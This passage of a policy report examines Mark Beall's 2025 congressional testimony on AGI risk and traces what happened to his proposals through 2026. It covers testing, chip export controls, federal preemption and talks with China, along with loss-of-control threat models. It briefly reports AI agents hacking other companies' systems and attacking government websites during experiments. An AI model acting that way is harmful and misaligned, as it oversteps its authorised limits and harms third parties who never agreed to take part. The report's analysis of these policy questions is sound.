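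Beall gave his most specific warning when Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked him what red line the United States couldn't let China cross. Beall named automated AI research and development. He said the danger starts when an AGI-level system could "build itself and build its successors". At that point each generation of AI could produce a more capable one, with people understanding less and less of the process.

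Moran had asked about China, but Beall's line applies just as much to American companies. He wanted the government to test such systems and hire people who understand them, but he wasn't proposing a ban. The line is less clear than he made it sound, since companies can automate research one task at a time and there may be no obvious moment when they cross it. Beall added that AI systems are "grown" rather than built and that "there is no science here". The second remark goes too far, given the experiments Clark had just described, but developers can't read a model's reasoning the way they can read ordinary software.

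The last questions were about jobs. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked for ideas beyond Clark's proposal to collect more data. Beall worried that people would become "not just unemployed" but "unemployable", because many AI companies say they want to replace all human work. He feared that living on a universal basic income would end in "the gulag", but he offered no policy to prevent this.

### What he told the conference but not Congress

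Beall had used the same two races and the same three verbs at the FAR.AI conference, but he went much further there. The table compares that talk, *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (Beall, 2025), with what he told Congress.

| Subject | FAR.AI talk, May 31 | Written statement | Spoken testimony, June 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with China | A "grand bargain" and an AGI treaty | "We may need a treaty" | Narrow dialogue if uncontrollable AI appears imminent |
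| Winning the race to superintelligence | Impossible, "only survived" | Impossible, "only survived" | Not addressed |
| Nationalizing AI development | Prepare it as an option | Absent | Absent |
| Alignment research | Funding to match the Manhattan Project | Absent | Absent |
| Time left | About 1,000 days | Absent | Unknown, though superintelligence could come in "several years" |
| Classified testing program | Yes | Absent | Yes |

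Beall told the conference that nationalization might become necessary if AGI threatened the constitutional order or concentrated too much power, though he said libertarians like himself would hate the idea. He also spent much of the talk on war, arguing that if governments believe the first country to reach AGI will dominate permanently, they will be tempted to attack data centers, assassinate researchers or fight over Taiwan's chip factories. He therefore wanted stronger missile defenses and plans for such attacks. None of these points came up in his testimony to Congress.

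A thousand days from the talk ends in late February 2028. At the hearing, it was Clark who gave the committee a date.

The most striking difference is that Beall did not ask Congress for alignment research. At FAR.AI, he had called this work perhaps the most critical defensive technology, and it is the only item in either program that would directly make a superintelligence controllable. Testing can show that a system is dangerous, and talks with China could allow more time to fix the problem.

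Beall's written statement to Congress did use the word "treaty". He was blunter aloud in one respect, telling members that people might "lose control" of advanced AI, a phrase that doesn't appear in the written statement.

### Reactions in 2025

People who worry about superintelligence were pleased with the hearing. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* said the members' awareness "would have been unthinkable just months ago". Peter Wildeford, who by 2026 was head of policy at AIPI, called the hearing the most "AGI-serious" discussion Congress had ever held.

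Zvi Mowshowitz, who had reviewed the Gladstone report the year before, was less impressed. In *Congress Asks Better Questions* (2025), he said of the whole hearing, "It's a start," and wrote that most of the talk assumed that beating China was what mattered. He liked Beall's distinction between two races and called the one toward superintelligence "the race that counts", which everyone loses by default, even if America comes first. He also praised Beall for saying plainly that people could become unemployable.

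Chairman Moolenaar's priorities didn't obviously change. Later that week he issued an AI policy framework, which the committee announced as *The US Must Win the AI Race* (House Select Committee on China). It called for "unleashing American innovators" to develop and deploy advanced models.

### Can the country speed up in only one race?

At FAR.AI, Beall said that America had to "dominate the first without triggering disaster in the second". That seems hard, because both races use the same chips, data centers, companies and researchers. Some of his proposals do separate them. For example, the Pentagon can make better use of existing models without anyone training a more capable one. But sales of current models help fund future ones, and Clark testified that AI companies keep buying more computing power than they had planned. Deregulation and a large export drive would probably speed up both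 races.

Beall partly answered this at the hearing. He told LaHood that the two countries' relative speed is what matters, and that the United States can accelerate, slow China down and keep its lead.

That works for the contest with China, but making superintelligence safe takes a certain amount of time no matter who is ahead. Suppose it takes five more years of research, and American companies could build superintelligence in three years and Chinese companies in four. If export controls push China's date back to six years, the United States can wait for the safety research and still be first. But if American companies also speed up and get there in two years, the safety research will be three years short, however far behind China is. A lead only helps if the country uses it to be cautious, and nothing in Beall's testimony would make American companies do that. Slowing China also wouldn't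 stop them from competing with one another.

The plan also depends on controls that work. Mahnken described China as a "fast follower" that improves on other countries' inventions. Mowshowitz pointed out that if this is right, the United States can't respond to every Chinese advance by going faster, because China will follow at the new pace. Beall had told the FAR.AI audience that export controls were perhaps too late.

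Mahnken had the opposite worry, that Americans would "tie ourselves in knots" over everything that could go wrong. He suspected, without offering evidence, that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about the risks. If he's right, that is a problem for Beall's dialogue too, because it needs someone in Beijing who shares the concern.

Clark denied that safety and speed were in conflict. He said airbags and seat belts helped car companies sell more cars, and that reliable AI will sell better too. Mowshowitz agreed that this is mostly true for now, but expected much sharper tradeoffs later. The analogy is weakest for loss of control, the danger Beall cares about most. Car buyers pay for airbags to protect themselves, but loss of control would hurt everyone, including people who never bought the product, so customers have less reason to pay to prevent it. Clark's answers also weren't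 entirely consistent. When Khanna asked whether some high-risk AI should face mandatory outside checks, Clark said it was too early, and that the question showed the challenge of "weighing safety versus moving ahead as quickly as possible".

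## What has happened to Beall's proposals since the hearing

Since June 2025, US policy has moved closer to Beall's proposals on testing AI models and on talking to China about the models' risks, but further from them on chip sales. None of the four bills closest to his proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026.

### What Beall has said since

The opinion article *The AI Deal of the Century* (RealClearWire, July 2025) used Beall's distinction between two races to argue for a deal with China limited to superintelligence.

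It is unclear whether Beall attended the forum on AGI that the Federation of American Scientists held at the Capitol that September. The federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) puts attendance at about 80 and mentions two congressmen, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, but not Beall. The forum followed the Chatham House Rule, which bars people from identifying who took part. The federation's *AI & Global Risk Capitol Hill Forum* (2026) lists him as a participant in a later event on May 20, 2026.

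Beall was most active in the spring of 2026. In late April he spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing with Steven Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology and Karson Elmgren of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). They went to make the American case on loss of control over AI, according to *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren 2026). Elmgren talked about ways to monitor AI systems, and Kelly about spotting early warning signs. Beall made a philosophical case for restraint that drew on Western and Confucian traditions. In May he published an article on the subject as President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing.

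He also joined a Senate panel with the futurist Ray Kurzweil and Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy. The invitation, *Approaching the National Security Implications of Artificial General Intelligence*, listed opening remarks from Senators Mark Warner and Mike Rounds. In the summer he went on television to discuss AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. According to Fox News' *Artificial intelligence agents could go rogue and hack companies*, he called for rules to stop unchecked agents from carrying out cyberattacks. He doesn't seem to have testified at another formal hearing, though he spoke at the House Oversight roundtable in April.

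Neither Beall nor AIPN appears to have taken a public position on banning superintelligence. Wu (2026) reported in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* on September 23 that progressives in Congress were introducing a bill to do so. AIPN's mid-2026 lobbying form predates that bill, so the bill's absence from the form doesn't indicate AIPN's position. Beall's earlier statements offer some support for both sides. He told Congress in writing that nobody can win the race to superintelligence, which is close to an argument for a ban, but in May he also wrote that America should compete without restraint on AI models. On this limited evidence, a ban that also bound China seems to fit his views better than one that bound only American companies.

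### Chips

The Chip Security Act would require location checks on advanced chips and make exporters tell the government when they learn that chips have been diverted. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would let the Commerce Department control the renting of restricted chips through cloud services. There is no sign that either bill has become law. The *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), the law firm Steptoe's list of selected AI bills, showed only one enacted law as of August 3, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which concerns intimate images published without consent.

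Meanwhile, the administration has loosened the controls that Beall wanted tightened. The Hudson Institute reports that in April 2025 the government blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. It says the government allowed those sales again in July, weeks after Beall's testimony, and also approved the more powerful H200 in December. According to California Insider's *Lawmakers Probe Trump Approval of Nvidia AI Chips Sales to China*, the government would take 25% of the proceeds.

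The sales have a volume limit, which IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* estimates at 900,000 chips, rising at first by about 150,000 a quarter. IAPS calls this about two years of Chinese chip production, though the production estimates it cites imply anywhere from a year and a half to four years. The estimated limit is nine times the number of chips that Beall told Congress were smuggled into China in 2024. Actual sales may be much lower, since Forkast describes the government approving small quantities at a time while resisting attempts by Congress to restrict its choices.

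In *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, published in the conservative outlet Townhall in May 2026, Beall wrote that Trump's approach to AI and China "is working" and that export controls should tighten. The article doesn't mention the H200, and it's hard to see how both claims could be true five months after the H200 decision. Beall was trying to get the president to add AI safety to a summit, which probably explains the tone.

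Beall's evidence that the chip controls matter was that everyone he met in China complained about them. The complaints suggest that the controls hurt China, but not that they slow it enough to justify their downsides. According to The Wire China, the writer Sebastian Mallaby also visited China and came back convinced that the controls had failed, though he and Beall both wanted the U.S. and Chinese governments to talk.

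### Testing

The AI Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the fall of 2025, comes closest to the classified testing program Beall had asked for. It would create a testing program in the Energy Department covering national security, civil liberties and labor protections, according to a Federation of American Scientists (2026) announcement. Developers would have to submit their most advanced models before deploying them, a requirement that would settle a question Beall left open at the hearing. The bill was still pending in August 2026, when Knapp (2026), in *Congress needs an AI framework now*, urged Congress to act on it.

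The narrower Advanced AI Security Readiness Act would direct the National Security Agency to write a guide to protecting advanced AI, including model weights, from theft by foreign governments. The guide would help keep China from getting a dangerous model, but it wouldn't help anyone determine whether a model was dangerous. The bill does not appear to have passed on its own, but Congress often adds short bills like this to its annual defense and intelligence acts, so its provisions may have advanced that way.

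The executive branch moved faster. Trump was due to sign an order on advanced AI on May 21, 2026, but delayed it. FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026) quotes his worry that it might "get in the way" of the American lead over China. In early June, he signed an order calling on developers to submit advanced models for voluntary federal review. That month the administration also used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw a model from public access. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) calls the month's measures an unprecedented expansion of federal oversight of frontier AI.

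The order is a real step toward what Beall proposed, but its review is voluntary, so it works only while companies cooperate, and the company with the most worrying model has the most to lose by submitting it. Concern about cyberattacks also prompted the order, so it may do more to address weaponization than loss of control.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, still lacks the permanent legal basis that AIPN wants for it, so it depends on each administration's goodwill. A spending package in January 2026 did include money for AI testing and standards, according to Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

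Events in the summer exposed a gap in all of these plans. Barrett (2026) recounts in *Making Sense of AI Dread?* that AI agents created by OpenAI hacked into another company's systems in July. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) say in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that badly designed experiments at AI companies led to attacks on the AI firm Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The models involved had not been released, so a law that requires testing before deployment could miss such incidents unless testers get access during development.

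The incidents also strengthen Beall's case. At the 2025 hearing, Jack Clark said that nobody had seen AI resist its makers outside an experiment. The summer's attacks began in experiments too, but they reached real targets that hadn't agreed to take part. The attacks still fall well short of what Beall means by loss of control, since careless testing can cause an attack even when people can still correct the system or shut it down.

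### Federal rules and state laws

Beall told Congress that it should ideally pass guardrails together with federal preemption. Six days later, on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a large budget bill. The moratorium would have preempted state laws without adding guardrails. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had sponsored a compromise to shorten it from ten years to five, but then turned against the compromise. She said it could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (Center for American Progress, 2025).

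Trump demanded a single federal AI standard in November 2025. In early December, Congress left a similar provision out of the annual defense bill after state legislators and attorneys general objected, according to a coalition letter, *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*. Days later, Trump issued an executive order calling for a national standard, according to Jung (2026) in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*.

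AIPN has backed at least one attempt to combine the two. In *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence*, Senator Blackburn (2026) names the network among the supporters of her draft TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. That fits what Beall told the hearing, but most of the provisions Blackburn describes have little to do with superintelligence. The draft would ban companion chatbots for minors, protect artists from unauthorized copies of their work and make data centers pay for their own power and water infrastructure. AIPN may have backed the bill because one this broad could include its own priorities, though Blackburn doesn't say what the network asked for.

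In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The 269-page draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought it was the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed. But he argues in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that it would preempt state law so broadly that, as written, it would do more harm than good. Industry, civil society and labor groups objected to the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). By August the sponsors had introduced the FRONTIER Act, which builds on the draft and covers transparency, oversight and incident reporting.

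Some of Beall's allies dispute his warning that thousands of state bills would slow American companies down. Knapp, who works for the Alliance for Secure AI, the group run by Beall's former super PAC partner, says this fear "bears little resemblance to reality". He argues that California, New York and Illinois are building on one another's laws, so a few states end up setting a national standard. He wants Congress to pass safety rules without first settling what happens to state laws. That seems the better approach if loss of control is the main worry, because the fight over preemption has already lasted more than a year, and an unfinished federal framework offers no protection.

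### Talks with China

At the hearing, Beall wanted a narrow dialogue with China if uncontrollable AI appeared imminent, but by May 2026 he wanted it to start right away. He proposed that Trump and Xi acknowledge shared AI risks in one sentence of a joint statement, and that each name an official to work out the details.

He called the idea a "competition floor". The United States would compete as hard as it could on chips, models and market share above the floor, while coordinating with China below it on weaponization and runaway AI. The floor would let a president talk to China without looking soft. But runaway AI would come from more capable models, so competing on models "without restraint" could create the danger that the coordination is supposed to prevent. The article also leaves out verification, though he had told Congress that any understanding would depend on it. He argued instead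 that a shared threat can hold an arrangement together "even when there is no trust".

The two governments seem to have moved toward talks. Before the May summit, they were considering three AI risks for the agenda, one of which was unexpected failures or loss of control, according to an analysis from Fudan University. By September they had said they would resume official talks after a two-year halt, and Jewish World Review cited a Reuters report that a meeting could come that month. It is unclear whether the meeting took place or what it achieved.

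Xi also gave an encouraging speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, calling for measures to "forestall loss of control", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* calls this his first known mention of that risk in connection with AI. It also cautions that Chinese policy often uses "control" to mean political control or cybersecurity, so Xi may not have meant what Beall means.

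In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), the Asia Society is more pessimistic. It found that Chinese regulators were mainly concerned with politically sensitive content, and thought proposals about loss of control were unlikely to make much progress with them. It saw more promise in cooperation against criminals or terrorists who misuse AI. Beall had come home believing that many officials understood the shared threat, but officials who agree to meet an American lobbyist about loss of control are probably more interested in it than their colleagues. If the Asia Society is right, talks may well happen without addressing loss of control, the risk Beall cares about most.

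### Has his timeline held up?

Beall's 1,000 days end around February 25, 2028, and 553 of them had passed by December 5, 2026. The summary of his talk presents them as time left to act, not as a forecast of when AGI will arrive, which makes the claim hard to test. If nothing dramatic has happened by March 2028, he could reasonably say that the time to prepare had run out anyway.

The obvious objection in 2025 was that most AI researchers didn't think AGI was imminent, which was a fair description of the field. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reported a survey of 2,778 researchers, whose combined answers gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. At the September 2025 forum, estimates ranged from within the decade to ten or twenty years away, and some people doubted that AGI was a coherent idea.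 But the Federation of American Scientists also noted that experts had kept shortening their forecasts.

Progress since then has weakened the objection a lot. A few months before the hearing, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, found that the best models succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person around an hour, and that this length had been doubling roughly every seven months. Later models were much more capable. Beall pointed out in Townhall that Mythos could find unpatched flaws in every major operating system.

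Neither result shows that AGI is near. METR's tasks mostly involved software, and succeeding half the time is far from reliable. Still, AI progress did not stall soon after the hearing.

Some specialists expect AGI or superintelligence a little later than Beall's deadline. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Rodriguez in a September 2025 interview that AGI could arrive by 2029. Kokotajlo isn't independent of AIPN, because Thomas Larsen worked for both AIPN and the AI Futures Project. According to Reed (2026), Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organization Resolution, thought in June 2026 that superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, which would be between mid-2028 and mid-2029.

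Beall's red line was AI that can "build itself and build its successors". AI now does some of that work. By July 2025, according to RealClearWire, it could optimize chip designs and was writing over 30% of new code at Microsoft and Google. It's less clear whether AI can decide which research is worth doing, or recognize when a promising result is wrong. AI probably can't yet do everything Beall described, and his definition leaves unclear how much of it would cross the line.

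Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for a slower timetable in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compared AI to electricity and argued that its effects would unfold over decades, because people and organizations would take that long to adapt to it even if the technology improved quickly.

Their argument works well against predictions that AI will soon transform the whole economy, because hospitals and courts change slowly however good the models get. It works less well against Beall's red line, because automated AI research would happen inside a few companies that are eager to adopt it and already have the computers. The summer's attacks didn't require society to reorganize either. Beall's position would have a more serious problem if AI could write code well but couldn't choose what to research. People would then stay involved in designing each new generation,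 and he would have more time than he thinks.

### How much AIPN changed

AIPN argued for many of these measures, but it is very hard to show that it caused any of them. The best-documented link is to Blackburn's draft, because the senator names the network as a supporter. But AIPN shares the credit for that draft with the Alliance for Secure AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the recording and film industries, and parents campaigning for child safety.

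The biggest push for testing probably came from Anthropic's Mythos model. Bullock dates the change in Washington to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos. The White House had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI, and AIPN had been lobbying for about a year by then. AIPN's briefings may have helped some officials understand why Mythos mattered, but the timing points much more strongly to the model than to the lobbying as the cause. The agents' attacks in July added to the alarm.

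AI companies also made the argument. Sam Altman told the UN Security Council in September that "we could lose control of the future to AI" (Hendrix, 2026, *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*). Barrett regards such warnings from technology executives as misdirection. Even if they are self-serving, they could influence politicians more than a small lobbying group does.

Other forces also explain the defeat of the 2025 moratorium. Blackburn cited concern for children, artists and conservatives, and state officials fought hard to keep their powers. On China, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had AI on the summit agenda before Beall's article appeared. While still in China, Kelly and colleagues learned that the administration had an ongoing effort to monitor risks such as runaway AI. Their trip may have helped prepare for talks on AI, but they don't claim to have created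 the opportunity.

AIPN has most clearly failed to get what it wanted on chips. More of the bills on its mid-2026 form concern export controls than any other subject. *National Security Experts Urge Lutnick to Stop Sales of Nvidia AI Chips* (Li, 2025) describes a July 2025 letter in which a group of national security experts made the same case, asking the government to keep blocking the H20. The administration went ahead with the H20 and approved the H200 less than five months later.
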